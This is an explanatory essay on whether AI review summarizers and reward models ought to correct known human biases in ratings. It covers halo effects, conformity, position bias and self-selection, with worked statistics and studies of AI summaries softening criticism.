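# Should AI aggregators correct known human biases in the evaluations they summarize?

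## What AI aggregators do with human evaluations

An AI aggregator turns many human evaluations into one output, such as a summary of hotel reviews, a star rating, or a model that scores chatbot answers. People make systematic errors when they rate and vote, and whoever runs the aggregator has to pass those errors on or try to correct them. Suppose a hotel has 100 guest ratings and a displayed average of 4.3 stars out of 5. Guests see the running average before they rate and drift toward it, and the front desk asks for reviews mainly from guests who seem happy. The site's operator compares these ratings with some from guests who weren't selected by staff and didn't see the average, and estimates that the two biases together raised the score by 0.3 stars. The page could show 4.3, the average of what guests entered, or 4.0, the operator's best estimate of what guests in general thought.

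The 0.3 is made up, but it isn't outlandish. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Ask More, Hear Less*, a study of review prompts on the video game store Steam, collect earlier estimates of what happens when somebody asks for a review. At four large retailers, ratings that followed an email prompt ran up to half a star above the ratings customers volunteered on the web. Hotels that joined Tripadvisor's programme for soliciting reviews saw their ratings rise by 0.151 stars. (It is not obvious that the higher number is the wrong one. Most customers never write anything, and those who do tend to have had a stay that departed from what they expected, so a prompt that reaches everybody may bring the average closer to the typical guest's opinion. The front desk in the example chooses whom to ask, which is a different matter.)

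### Noise, bias and the target

An evaluation is a person's recorded judgement, such as a review, a star rating, a vote between two answers, or a referee's score. The target quantity is whatever the summary should report. If 100 guests rate a hotel and their mean rating is 4.3, the target could be the average opinion of those guests, the average opinion of everyone who stayed, or how good the hotel is this month. Bias is an error that pushes many evaluations in the same direction relative to a stated target, so averaging does not remove it. If the target is the mean of the 100 ratings, 4.3 is exact and there is nothing to correct, but the same figure could be well off as a measure of how good the hotel is this month.

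Aggregators can easily mix two targets. Amazon says in its guide to customer reviews that it calculates star ratings with a model instead of a simple average, giving more weight to newer reviews and to reviews from verified buyers. It describes its goal as ratings that honestly reflect what customers think, but it justifies the extra weight on newer reviews by saying that products improve or decline. The first target is customers' opinions, and the second is the product's current quality. If a blender got worse last spring, thousands of earlier buyers may still have a good and accurate opinion of the one they bought.

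The arithmetic of averaging explains why bias needs separate treatment. Write guest $i$'s rating as

$$x_i = \theta + b + \varepsilon_i,$$

where $\theta$ is the target, $b$ is the error that the guests share (their average push, if it moves some more than others), and $\varepsilon_i$ is that guest's own scatter: a bad mood, a room above the bar. In the average of $n$ independent ratings the scatter mostly cancels. What remains of it has a typical size, the standard error, equal to the standard deviation of the ratings divided by $\sqrt{n}$. With 100 ratings and a standard deviation of 1, the standard error is 0.1. With 10,000 ratings it is 0.01. Nothing divides $b$, so a shared error of 0.3 stays 0.3 however many ratings arrive.

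For the hotel, a hundred times as many ratings would cut the typical total error only from about 0.32 to 0.30. Meanwhile the usual 95 percent interval around the average would shrink from 4.1–4.5 to 4.28–4.32, and both intervals miss the true 4.0. More data makes the wrong answer look better established. Nor does the spread of the ratings give the problem away, because taking 0.3 off every one of them leaves the standard deviation at 1. (Guests who copy each other also break the assumption of independence, so the real standard error is larger than the formula's.)

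### Review summaries

The economists Dai, Jin and colleagues point out that each new review adds information but also adds to the reading, so platforms need an easy measure of the whole. Shoppers and travellers now usually find a machine-written summary above the reviews. Tripadvisor told the British consumer group Which? that its language models read the previous 12 months of reviews and summarise the most common themes, treating reviews equally whatever their rating. Other companies follow different rules, according to the travel trade outlet PhocusWire. Booking.com summarises properties with 15 or more written reviews from the past three years. Google publishes no summary on Maps when it can't find a consistent theme. GetYourGuide, which sells tours, always includes the most common piece of constructive feedback, so the summary includes a complaint even when nearly everybody loved the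 tour.

Rules like these determine what readers learn. Which? found a Tripadvisor summary that called cleanliness at a Cape Verde resort "spotless". The site carried 32 one- and two-star reviews of the resort from December 2025 to April 2026, and 14 of them said someone in the reviewer's party had become seriously ill from food poisoning. Tripadvisor rejects the premise of the investigation. It points out that readers can click through to the quotes behind each summary, and that it suppresses summaries on listings with warnings of incidents such as death, drugging or sexual assault. Even without a malfunction, a rule that reports the most common themes could have produced the "spotless" summary if most guests praised the rooms.

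Summaries may also change later reviews. *AI hotel review summaries may make booking easier* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes two journal studies of this effect. In Singapore, the number of new Tripadvisor reviews fell by an estimated 27.5 percent after the site introduced AI summaries, with a steeper fall among high ratings. On the travel site Ctrip, hotel ratings became lower and more scattered once summaries appeared. In a separate experiment, people who read positively slanted summaries expected more of their trip, which would explain some of the disappointment. Neither study tracked how the new reviews affected later summaries, but an operator who estimates a bias today can't assume it will be the same size next year.

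### Preference labels and reward models

A preference label records that a person preferred one AI answer to another. To collect one, a chatbot's developer has the model write two answers to a prompt and asks somebody which is better. Some schemes allow ties. In *RENEW* (2026), a paper on learning from such comparisons, a label of 0.5 means "equally preferred". People cannot judge every answer that a model produces during training, so the developer trains a second model, called the reward model, to predict their judgements. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes the usual way to build one, which is to take a trained language model, remove the part that outputs words, and attach a layer that outputs a single number, the score.

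*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) describes a process in which developers use human labels to train a reward model, then use that model's scores to train a chatbot. The last stage uses reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error that makes high-scoring answers more likely. The scores are used by a training algorithm rather than read by travellers or shoppers, and they affect the public through how the chatbot behaves.

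Turning votes into scores takes a statistical model, and the standard choice is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. It gives each competitor a strength $s$ and makes the probability that A beats B the logistic function of the difference in their strengths:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}.$$

If A has strength 1.5 and B has strength 0.5, the difference is 1, and $1/(1+e^{-1})$ is about 0.73, so A should win roughly 73 votes in 100. Conversely, 73 wins in 100 imply a difference of about 1. Strengths of 11.5 and 10.5 would give the same 0.73 because only the difference matters, so a score is meaningful only in comparison with other scores.

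In a reward model, the strength is the number that the network outputs for a given prompt and answer. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes training as logistic regression on reward differences. Training adjusts the network so that its predicted probabilities fit the recorded choices. Each pair is weighted by one minus the probability that the network currently gives to the recorded winner. If the network scores the winner 1 point above the loser, the pair has a weight of 0.27, and if it scores the winner 1 point below, the weight is 0.73. Labels that contradict the network therefore get the most weight, whether the person who gave them judged well or was distracted.

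Shared errors go through this machinery intact. Suppose A and B are equally good, but every voter sees A first, and coming first is worth 0.3 on the strength scale. A then wins 57 percent of the votes. Ten thousand votes pin down the 57 percent very precisely, and a reward model that has no record of the order will credit the advantage to something in A's text. (Shuffling the order for each voter would hand the advantage to A and B equally often, so a change in how the developer collects the votes can turn this particular bias into noise.)

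The labels also may not reflect a single opinion. *From Approximation to Emergence* lists fatigue, task instructions, the rater's expertise and disagreement about values among the things that labels reflect. Fatigue looks like a source of error while disagreement about values doesn't, yet the reward model has to combine both into one number. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) denies that pooling many people's comparisons recovers a neutral "human preference". It says the score reflects an aggregation rule, which the developer sets, often unintentionally, by choosing whom to sample and how to fit the model. That seems right, and it means that a developer who doesn't correct the labels has still chosen how to combine them.

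### Scientific synthesis

Researchers were combining one another's findings long before language models existed. In a meta-analysis, a statistician pools the numerical results of separate studies, usually giving more weight to the more precise ones. AI tools can now search the papers, extract the findings and draft the conclusion in words. Doctors, the panels that write treatment guidelines, and government officials use the output, while journal editors and funding bodies may use a summary of referees' reports. A referee's score is an evaluation, and so is a study's written interpretation of its data. Although a trial's measured effect is not an opinion, people decide whether to publish it and how to describe it. If ten teams test a useless drug and only the three that happened to see a benefit publish, an aggregator that repeats the published record unchanged will report a benefit. Most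 readers of a synthesis want to know whether the drug works, not what its investigators believe. Researchers can sometimes estimate the bias by using an external standard, meaning information from outside the evaluations, such as a large randomized experiment. Such a standard is harder to think of for qualities like a hotel's charm.

### What hangs on the number

Small differences in a displayed score affect revenue. *Reviews, Reputation, and Revenue* (2011), by Michael Luca of Harvard Business School, combined restaurant ratings from the review site Yelp with revenue data from the Washington State Department of Revenue. Good food attracts both high ratings and customers, so simply comparing restaurants would not show whether the ratings themselves raised revenue. Luca instead used the way Yelp rounded its averages. As The Harvard Crimson (2011) explained, a restaurant averaging 3.24 appeared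 with three stars and one averaging 3.25 with three and a half. Restaurants just above and below that cutoff are about equally good, so a jump in revenue there comes from the displayed stars. Luca estimated that one extra star raises revenue by 5 to 9 percent. Ratings affected revenue at independent restaurants but not at chains.

With the same rounding, the invented hotel's 4.3 is displayed as four and a half stars and its corrected 4.0 as four. The hotel would lose half a displayed star, and with it 2.5 to 4.5 percent of its revenue if hotels respond as independent restaurants do, which Luca did not test. That is a large loss to impose on an owner based on an estimate. But if the estimate is right, some of that revenue would otherwise have gone to better hotels nearby.

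AI assistants also use these ratings. Baig, Gillani and Ali (2026), in *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?*, asked twelve language models to choose among five fictitious hotels with randomly varied features. The models recommended a 4.3-star hotel 10.1 percentage points more often than a 3.9-star one, an advantage equivalent to about $40 a night in price. An error in one aggregator's rating can therefore distort another's advice. The models also favored the hotel listed first, an advantage equivalent to about $12 a night, and almost never mentioned list position when they gave their reasons. So an AI system used to correct human position bias may have position bias itself.

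Three questions about the hotel are easy to confuse but need separate answers. One is whether the ratings are biased. That depends on how guests came to rate as they did and on whose opinions the operator wants the ratings to represent. The same ratings can be biased as a measure of what everyone who stayed thought, yet unbiased for everyone who reviewed.

An aggregator's operator may know that ratings run high without knowing by how much, so correcting them can make the result less accurate. Suppose the average rating is 4.3 and the operator lowers it to 4.0. If the ratings were only 0.1 too high, the true figure is 4.2, and the correction has increased the error from 0.1 to 0.2.

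Whether the aggregator may apply the correction is a separate question from whether the 0.3 is accurate. Even if it is exactly right, the guests entered scores that average 4.3, and a traveller who sees 4.0 under the words "average guest rating" will believe something false about what they entered. The operator could print "adjusted" beside the figure, which would help the traveller but do little for an owner who disputes the estimate and had no say in it.

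## How halo effects, conformity and position distort evaluations

A hotel owner whose displayed rating falls from 4.3 to 4.0 will want evidence that guests drift toward the average they see. The ratings alone can't provide it, because guests at a good hotel see a high average and then give high ratings that they might well have given anyway. To test for an effect, researchers change one thing at random and keep everything else the same. They have done this with a teacher's manner, the first vote on a comment and the order of films on a menu.

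### Halo effects

In a halo effect, an overall impression or one striking trait influences the ratings of separate traits. The psychologist Edward Thorndike named the effect in 1920, after studying how army officers rated their men. *Procedures in employment psychology*, an old textbook, repeats some of his figures. When one judge rated 137 aviation cadets, the ratings for intelligence correlated 0.58 with those for leadership, 0.51 with physique and 0.64 with character, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Intelligence and physique are unlikely to be that closely related, which suggests that a halo effect raised the correlation.

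A correlation between ratings of two traits doesn't prove a halo effect. *The Halo Effect* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) gives two other explanations. Pleasant people may really be better looking on average, or raters' tastes in personality may happen to match their tastes in looks. For example, a football player who likes hearty manners and brawn and a drama student who likes wit and a lean look will each rate the men they find likable as handsome, though neither judgement influenced the other. The first explanation matters more for hotels. A manager who keeps the rooms clean probably also trains the front desk, so cleanliness and service scores should correlate, and an aggregator that removed the whole correlation as halo would discard accurate information about the hotels.

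A guest who liked a hotel may assume that the pool she never visited was good, which is a guess about a missing fact. Nisbett and Wilson tested whether an impression can also change people's judgement of something they can observe directly. They filmed two seven-minute interviews with the same Belgian teacher. He was warm and enthusiastic in one and cold in the other, where he explained that he set weekly quizzes because students can't be trusted to do the reading. Of 118 psychology students at the University of Michigan, half saw each version. Most of those who saw the warm version found his physical appearance appealing, while most of those who saw the cold version found it irritating. Students who saw the cold version also rated his mannerisms and accent lower. The paper gives test statistics rather than effect sizes, but with two equal groups they work out to differences of about 0.9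 standard deviations for appearance and 0.7 each for mannerisms and accent.

He may have smiled more when he was being nice. To check, the researchers showed the films without sound to 34 other students, who rated his looks and mannerisms almost the same in both films. These students couldn't hear whether he spoke with a lighter accent when friendly, so the accent result is less certain.

The students did not notice the halo effect. Most of those the researchers asked said that their liking for the teacher had not affected their ratings of his traits. Students who had seen the cold version believed instead that his looks, mannerisms and accent had made them like him less. A review site therefore can't find halo effects by asking its reviewers. Someone who writes that the decor was tired may be honestly reporting an opinion that a rude receptionist helped to form. To correct for the effect,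 an aggregator would also need to know where a rating without any halo would fall between the warm and cold ratings. The experiment measured only the difference between those two, because it had no neutral teacher.

Raters can also form an impression before they see what they are rating. Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, had 162 people work with one of six language models. Each person first saw a page that described the model accurately, as a better one, or as a worse one, so someone could be using GPT-3.5 while believing it was GPT-5. The description's influence on ratings is strictly an expectation effect rather than a halo effect, because the impression doesn't come from another trait of the thing rated. Before use, people in the oversold group rated the model's intelligence 5.46 out of 7, and people in the undersold group rated it 4.79.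 After three tasks the gap had narrowed but not closed. The quality of people's work depended on the model they actually used, and the description had no measurable effect on it.

The paper concludes that users' evaluations measure expectation management "at least as much as" the model itself, which goes further than its evidence. The claim rests on how much people's impressions changed during the session, which was related to whether the model had met their expectations but not to the quality of their work. But an inflated first impression has more room to decline, however well the model performs. The quality scores, which came from GPT-5, were also noisy. They correlated at only 0.30 with human raters' scores, and the raters agreed with one another no better. Such noise can hide a moderate link between work quality and changes in impression. Participants also believed they knew which model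 they were using, whereas in a public arena where people vote between two anonymous answers, a model's reputation can influence the vote only if the voter recognizes the model from its style.

### Conformity

Conformity means that an evaluation moves toward those the evaluator has already seen. From outside it looks just like independent agreement: ten diners who each liked a restaurant and ten who copied the first one leave the same row of stars. (Copying isn't always an error, since other people's ratings carry information.)

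The best-known experiment, reported in *Social Influence Bias* (Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, 2013), used a news site where readers vote each other's comments up or down. Over five months, the researchers took 101,281 comments and randomly gave some one upvote, gave others one downvote, and left the rest alone. The next reader was 32 percent more likely to upvote a comment that had been given an upvote, so if 5 readers in 100 would upvote an untouched comment, between 6 and 7 would upvote one of these. The upvoted comments' final scores were 25 percent higher on average. An added downvote attracted more downvotes, but also upvotes from readers who seem to have wanted to correct it, and in the long run the two cancelled out.

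A free vote influences later votes at least partly by changing people's opinions, and not only by drawing attention to the comment. Taylor's *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, a short summary for general readers, explains how the team distinguished the two effects. They followed the same users over time and saw who voted, who abstained and which way the votes went. The treated comments collected more votes, though not from a noticeably different kind of voter, and the share of upvotes changed within groups of similar users.

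Conformity also does damage that a shift in the average doesn't capture. Sterner (2026), in *Biases in online reputation systems*, a survey of the empirical literature, classes it mainly as a failure of independence: the average may move up or down depending on the context, but later ratings always partly repeat earlier ones. To see what that costs, suppose that every pair among $n$ ratings has the same correlation $\rho$. Their average is then only as precise as the average of

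$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent ratings. With 100 ratings and a correlation of 0.1, that comes to about 9. With 10,000 ratings it is still only 10. The standard error of the invented hotel's average would be 0.33 instead of 0.1, larger than the bias that the operator wants to remove.

People don't always follow the crowd, however. *Culling the Herd* (Godinho de Matos, Ferreira and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment with a telecommunications company that rented films through its customers' televisions for $1.30 to $5.20 each. The company added a menu of the 15 films with the most recent "likes", sorted from most to fewest. In randomly chosen weeks over a 24-week period, it swapped the like counts of some films, which also swapped their places on the menu. In all, 22,043 subscribers rented from the menu.

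Moving a film up one place raised its weekly rentals by about 4 percent, so the false ranking influenced what people watched. It had much less influence on whether they liked the films afterwards. A film that the company had moved up received 33 percent fewer new likes than a film that belonged in that place, and a film that it had moved down received 30 percent more. So when the company next sorted the films without manipulation, they moved back toward their true places.

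The paper tentatively suggests that the films recovered, unlike the upvoted comments, because people already knew something about the films. Consistent with this, moving a film by one place had an effect 84 percent smaller among the titles with the most votes on the film site IMDb than among the others. But the two settings differ in other ways. Renters had paid and then watched the whole film, while a reader can upvote a comment after a glance. The evidence is also thinner than the number of subscribers suggests, since only 113 of the 1,017 weekly observations involved a film that the company had moved. For an aggregator, this plausibly means that early ratings affect later ones less for a famous hotel than for a new guesthouse, so correcting both by the same amount would be wrong for at least one of them.

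### Position

Position bias means that people choose or rate an item differently because of where or when it appears. It is easy to mistake for merit, because sites try to put the best items at the top. It is also easy to mistake for conformity, because many sites sort by votes, so more votes give an item a more visible place as well as a higher score. *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (Glenski and Weninger, 2016) describes an earlier experiment in which Lerman and Hogg showed people the same posts in different orders. Sorting by popularity gave inconsistent results, because small early differences in votes grew. Random order gave the least biased ratings, but it also showed people many dull posts.

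The film experiment comes close to separating position from conformity because premium subscribers saw how many likes a film had, while standard subscribers saw only the order. Moving a film up one place in the menu raised rentals by 4.7 percent among premium subscribers and by 1.6 percent among standard ones. The 1.6 percent is the nearest estimate here of a pure position effect, but it is weak evidence, significant only at the 10 percent level. The 3.1-point difference can't simply be credited to the likes, because standard subscribers had to click down ten times to reach the menu, and those who did were probably willing to hunt for a good film.

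Being on the menu mattered far more than the position within it. When the company moved a film from the general catalogue to the menu, rentals roughly doubled among standard subscribers and rose about sevenfold among premium ones. These figures measure rentals rather than ratings, but a film gets no likes if nobody rents it, and a review gets no "helpful" votes if the site buries it on page nine.

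When people vote between two chatbot answers shown in random order, the better answer comes second half the time, so voters with no position bias will choose the second answer in half of all votes. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) reports that people preferred the second answer "almost exactly 50% of the time". This is evidence against position bias only if the answers were shuffled before people voted. Shuffling them afterwards would produce an even split however biased the voters were.

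The same paper finds a clear position bias in LLM judges, language models that evaluate texts in place of people. All three judges it tested chose the second answer too often, and one of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5, did so more than 60 percent of the time. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of such judges, uses a stricter check by showing them each pair in both orders. On average, the judges picked whichever answer came first, both times, in 15 percent of comparisons, and whichever came second in 4 percent. They gave the same verdict in both orders only 65 percent of the time. Because the two studies found biases in opposite directions, a developer who used either figure to correct a different judge's verdicts could easily make them worse.

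### Who writes a review

Self-selection affects who writes reviews, so it can distort an average rating even when every reviewer is accurate. Suppose 900 guests would rate a hotel 4 and 100 would rate it 1, for a true average of 3.7. If 5 percent of the satisfied guests and 20 percent of the unhappy ones write a review, the site receives 45 fours and 20 ones, and shows an average of 3.1. No individual review needs correcting, because the error comes from unhappy guests being overrepresented.

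Sterner separates two filters on who writes reviews. First, only buyers can review a product, and they tended to expect more of it than people who passed it over. Second, buyers with extreme experiences write reviews more often than those with moderate ones. The balance between satisfied and dissatisfied reviewers differs from site to site. On eBay, where more than 99 percent of feedback was positive, Dellarocas and Wood estimated that buyers had been satisfied in only 79 percent of transactions. Many of the other buyers left no feedback, some because sellers could retaliate with bad feedback. In a study of hotel reviews, by contrast, very dissatisfied guests posted more often than very satisfied ones.

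Self-selection and conformity are hard to separate outside an experiment. Retailers' email requests for reviews tend to raise ratings, and they often link to a page that doesn't show earlier reviews. The email changes who writes and the page changes what they have just read, so the rise can't be attributed to either change alone. Brandes and Dover, whose work Sterner also covers, found that even rain at a reviewer's home, long after a hotel stay, made a review more likely and its rating lower.

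### From one platform to another

Glenski and Weninger tested the effect of a single added vote on Reddit, where users post links and vote on posts and comments. If the effect were a fixed feature of human nature, it should be about the same size there as on other sites. For several months from September 2013, their program gave random upvotes and downvotes to 93,019 posts and, separately, to a comparable number of comments. They recorded the scores four days later.

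| Setting | One random upvote | One random downvote |
|---|---|---|
| Comments on the news site (Muchnik and colleagues) | Final score 25% higher | No lasting effect on average |
| Reddit posts (Glenski and Weninger) | Final score 11% higher | Final score 5% lower |
| Reddit comments (Glenski and Weninger) | No clear effect | Final score 37% lower |

The Reddit comments come close to reversing the original result. Some of the disagreement may be statistical, because a few extremely popular items dominate the averages, and whether the upvote helped comments depends on the test used. But there is good reason to expect a real difference, because Reddit sorts by score. A downvote also moved a comment down the page, where fewer people were likely to see it and counter the downvote, so the experiment measured the effects of conformity and position together.

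Results also varied by topic within the original site. According to MIT News, upvotes led to more upvotes on stories about politics, business, and culture and society, but not on those about economics, IT, "fun" or general news. Duncan Watts, who ran some of the first large experiments on social influence, asked whether the positive bias was specific to that site or common to online feedback in general. The researchers could not name the site for legal reasons, so it is hard for others to judge how closely it resembles their own sites.

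The effect of asking for reviews is also hard to predict. In the studies Sterner surveys, prompted reviews were more positive than unprompted ones at online retailers and on Tripadvisor. But when Airbnb offered guests coupons for reviewing places that had no reviews yet, the new reviews were more negative than unprompted ones. An operator who lowered Airbnb's coupon ratings because prompts had raised ratings at retailers would correct in the wrong direction.

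The direction and size of a "known" bias have usually been measured on one platform, with one population, at one time. There is good evidence that impressions spread from one trait to another and that people respond to the ratings they see, but the size of these effects often differs between settings, and sometimes the direction does too. A measurement can also go out of date on its own platform. In July 2014, a few months after the voting experiments ended, Reddit stopped showing separate totals of upvotes and downvotes and switched to an approximate score. It has also hidden new scores for a short time to prevent cascades of copied votes. Correcting today's Reddit votes by the 11 percent would therefore rely on a measurement made with a display that voters no longer see.

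## What a faithful summary has to be faithful to

Suppose a shopping site has 100 reviews of an electric heater. Eighty praise how quickly and quietly it warms a room. The other twenty are negative, and all report that the plug overheated. Even if none of the reviewers misjudged anything, the site has to decide what its summary should be faithful to, because the summary will differ depending on whether it reflects the words they wrote, how opinion divided among them, what happened with their heaters, or the opinions of everyone who bought one.

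### Four summaries of one heater

A summary is faithful to the reviewers' words if every statement in it comes from a review and keeps its meaning. "Customers like this quiet, fast heater" passes that test, and so does "Customers warn that the plug overheats". The test doesn't cover what the summary leaves out. Tripadvisor's links to the quotes behind each summary help readers check only this kind of faithfulness. As Nordqvist notes, a digest of genuine positive comments still gives an unbalanced account if it keeps omitting credible warnings.

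A summary that is faithful to the distribution of opinion also gives the proportions, as in "Four in five reviewers like the heater, and one in five report an overheating plug." Faithful representation usually means combining these first two kinds of fidelity, so that the summary reports what the evaluators said in proportion and without changing its content or tone.

A summary of the experiences behind the reviews would probably start with "The plug overheated for at least 20 of 100 reviewers." The eighty positive reviews don't cancel out those reports, because someone who wrote "lovely and quiet" in the first week may own a heater whose plug will overheat in January. Opinions about noise can offset one another, but one buyer's pleasure in a quiet heater doesn't make up for another's melted socket. This kind of summary is harder to write, because the aggregator has to work out from the text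 what physically happened, and it can get that wrong. For example, some of the twenty may have felt a plug that was only normally warm.

The opinions of all customers are different again. Suppose 20 percent of unhappy buyers and 5 percent of the rest write reviews, as with the hotel guests in the earlier example. The 20 negative reviews then represent 100 buyers and the 80 positive ones represent 1,600, so the plug overheated for about 6 percent of buyers, not 20 percent. The site would need to know both response rates to print that figure, and the reviews don't contain them.

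Within any of the four, the site must also decide how much room to give each view. In a five-sentence summary, proportional coverage gives four sentences to the praise and one to the plug, while equal coverage gives each side half the space. Equal coverage works for the heater, but if only one reviewer in 100 dislikes the colour, that complaint gets as much space as everything the other 99 enjoyed. Proportional coverage can leave out rare but serious problems. If three plugs in 100 caught fire, a five-sentence summary would have no room to mention the fires.

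*Polarity Calibration for Opinion Summarization* (Lei, Song and colleagues, 2024) argues that a summarizer should present conflicting opinions in proportion. The case for this is strongest on matters of taste, where readers mostly want to know how likely they are to agree with the majority. For a hazard, severity matters as well as frequency, so a summary can give it more space than its frequency alone would justify. "Three of 100 reviewers reported a fire" can take up half the summary and still tell the reader exactly how common such reports were.

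### The argument for faithfulness

The case for leaving reviewers' biases alone has three premises: readers take a summary as a report of what other people said, reviewers have a claim not to be misreported, and readers can adjust for bias themselves. If all three are true, an operator who corrects for bias without telling readers deceives them and wrongs reviewers, and readers gain nothing they couldn't have worked out themselves.

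Readers plausibly expect a report when a summary begins "customers say" and sits above the customers' reviews, but they read it to decide whether to buy. *AI Summaries Overrepresent Fake Reviews* (Zhai and Ching, 2026) quotes Vaughn Schermerhorn, Amazon's director of community shopping, on the purpose of its summaries. Schermerhorn describes a paragraph about the features and sentiment that reviewers often mention, which is a report. But the stated aim is to "help customers determine at a glance whether a product is right for them", which sounds more like advice. A buyer who wants to know whether a heater is safe has little use for an accurate account of other people's mistakes. That is a good reason for the site to offer advice, but it doesn't change what "customers say" means. The site can give advice under another heading, and the text labelled "customers say" should report what customers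 said.

Reviewers' claim to a faithful summary seems to protect the content of what they said more than their share of the space. Someone who warned strangers about a plug can fairly complain if the site turns the warning into "some found it a little warm". Paid writers of fake reviews have no such claim. But a summary of 100 reviews names nobody, and if the operator shifts a proportion from 20 percent to 15, it is hard to find the person whose view it misreported. Reviewers may not even want a proportional share. The person who wrote about the plug wanted buyers to know, and would surely rather see the fault in the first line than get exactly one fifth of the summary.

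Many shoppers know that ratings run high, so they discount them and treat 4.3 stars as ordinary. If a site silently lowers the invented hotel's 4.3 to the true 4.0, a reader who still takes off the usual 0.3 gets 3.7, which is as far below the truth as the raw average was above it. But to discount correctly, readers must know the direction and size of the bias, which vary from site to site. A summary also removes clues that a careful reader would use, such as dates or ten reviews with the same phrasing.

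There is a little evidence on how readers adjust. Choi and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Disclosure Backfires*, ran a long experiment on an Asian car-selling site. According to Holtz (2026), in *Generative AI as a market intermediary*, labelling a balanced summary as AI-written increased engagement early on and reduced purchases later, compared with the same summary unlabelled. Holtz, who discussed the study at a US Federal Trade Commission conference, worries that the pattern may hold for only a couple of its many treatment groups. If the pattern is real, readers adjust for who wrote a summary, but they may not adjust for how far off the reviews are.

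The premise about discounting seems the weakest of the three. Without it, the other two still imply that an operator shouldn't present corrected opinions as a report of what people said, but they don't rule out correcting the opinions and labeling the result as corrected.

### Changes of tone in single reviews

The argument also depends on the assumption that a summary is faithful if nobody has deliberately corrected it. Computer scientists at the University of California San Diego tested how often language models change the tone of what they summarize, and reported different rates in two versions of their paper. The version posted in July 2025, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues' *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, gives 21.86 percent, an average for four models over product reviews and news interviews. The version published that December, Alessa,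 Somane and colleagues' *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, gives 26.42 percent. The team had added two newer models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma 3 27B, which changed the tone of the interviews in 45.9 and 41.9 percent of cases. On product reviews alone, the average for all six models works out to 22.4 percent.

Each summary in this test condensed one long Amazon review, so it isn't a test of aggregation. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, labelled the review and the summary as positive, neutral or negative, and the team counted any difference between the two labels as a change. In one example, a reviewer lists things to like about a tablet, then things to dislike, and finally returns it. GPT-4o-mini labelled the review neutral and the summary negative, but the summary keeps the likes, the dislikes and the return, so it is hard to see what the summarizing model got wrong.

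The labels are also noisy. In their replies to peer reviewers, Alessa and colleagues report that GPT-4o-mini matched human ratings on 92 percent of 500 Amazon reviews. If it erred independently on 8 percent of reviews and 8 percent of summaries, the two labels would differ about 15 percent of the time even if no summary changed the tone. The true figure is probably lower, because a review that is hard to classify tends to have a summary that is also hard to classify. Still, three of the original four models changed the label on only 14.5 to 16 percent of product reviews, and noise could explain a good part of that. One peer reviewer also pointed out that the study has no human summaries for comparison.

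The most common change on product reviews was from positive to neutral, and Alessa and colleagues conclude that the models tend to play down praise. Their figures support this only for Phi-3-mini, which made 23.8 percent of the reviews less positive and 10.7 percent more positive. GPT-3.5 made 8.1 percent less positive and 7.9 percent more positive, and the two Llama models were nearly as balanced, so the changes from these three models look more like noise than bias.

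Large changes do affect what readers say they would buy. The team showed 70 people either original reviews of products such as headsets and radios or AI summaries of those reviews. The researchers deliberately picked summaries that had turned a neutral or negative review positive. People who read the summaries said they would buy the product in 84 percent of cases, compared with 52 percent for the originals. UC San Diego's announcement, *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, calls this "32% more likely", but it is a difference of 32 percentage points, or about 62 percent in relative terms. The original four models turned about 4 percent of product reviews positive in this way, so the experiment measures the harm of a rare, serious distortion rather than the effect of a typical summary.

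### One summary against the average of many reviews

In *Soft Deception by Design*, Quan and Shen (2026) compared the AI summaries of 905 Tripadvisor hotels in 21 American cities with 96,630 reviews from the preceding year. They measured tone with VADER, a program that scores a text from −1 to +1 according to its positive and negative words. The summaries averaged 0.94 and the reviews 0.71. The gap was wider for hotels with few reviews and reached about 0.45 for low-rated hotels. Quan and Shen conclude that the summaries soften criticism most where travellers most need it.

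Holtz called the result striking but asked whether it would survive a different measure of sentiment. There is good reason to ask. VADER adds up the values of the words in a text to get a sum $S$, then squeezes the sum into its range:

$$\text{score} = \frac{S}{\sqrt{S^2 + 15}}.$$

A long text that is mostly positive therefore scores close to 1. Suppose a hotel has eight reviews, seven scoring 0.95 and an angry one scoring −0.95. Their average is 0.71. Now suppose a proportional summary has seven positive sentences worth 2 points each and one negative sentence worth −2. The sum is 12 and the score is $12/\sqrt{159}$, or 0.95. The summary scores 0.24 above the average review, almost the gap that Quan and Shen found, even though it is proportional. This is because the negative sentence only subtracts 2 points from a large sum, whereas the angry review enters the average as a full −0.95.

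With two angry reviews out of eight, the same arithmetic gives a gap of 0.43, so the method can also make summaries seem to flatter worse hotels more. That doesn't prove the slant is an artefact, because VADER has other rules, such as those for negation and emphasis, and real reviews vary more than the two kinds in this example. The arithmetic also doesn't readily explain why hotels with few reviews had wider gaps. Quan and Shen repeated their comparison with another statistical test, with only the latest six months of reviews, and across cities and price levels, but all these checks used the same kind of score. A better check would be to have people write proportional summaries for some of the hotels and score those too.

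### Majorities and fake reviews

Lei and colleagues largely avoid the length problem by scoring each sentence separately, from 0 for negative to 1 for positive, and averaging the scores for the reviews and for the summary. They tested summarizers on 200 Amazon products and found that systems trained on mostly positive reviews tended to exaggerate the majority view and drop complaints. CopyCat, a system from 2020, missed the average tone of the reviews by 0.29, and GPT-4 by 0.17. Human-written summaries missed it by 0.14, though they came from professional review sites and list pros and cons separately, so they aren't an ideal baseline. On political news the gap between GPT-4 and people was larger, 0.21 against 0.15.

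A preference for common themes can also reward dishonest sellers. According to Zhai and Ching, Amazon's summarizer extracts the keywords that reviews mention most often, then judges sentiment using only the reviews that contain them. Honest buyers tend to describe particular experiences, while people paid to praise a product they hardly know write about its general merits, so their reviews resemble one another. Zhai and Ching say that fake reviews are overrepresented if the average fake mentions more of the extracted keywords than the average genuine review, and several methods of finding common themes gave that result.

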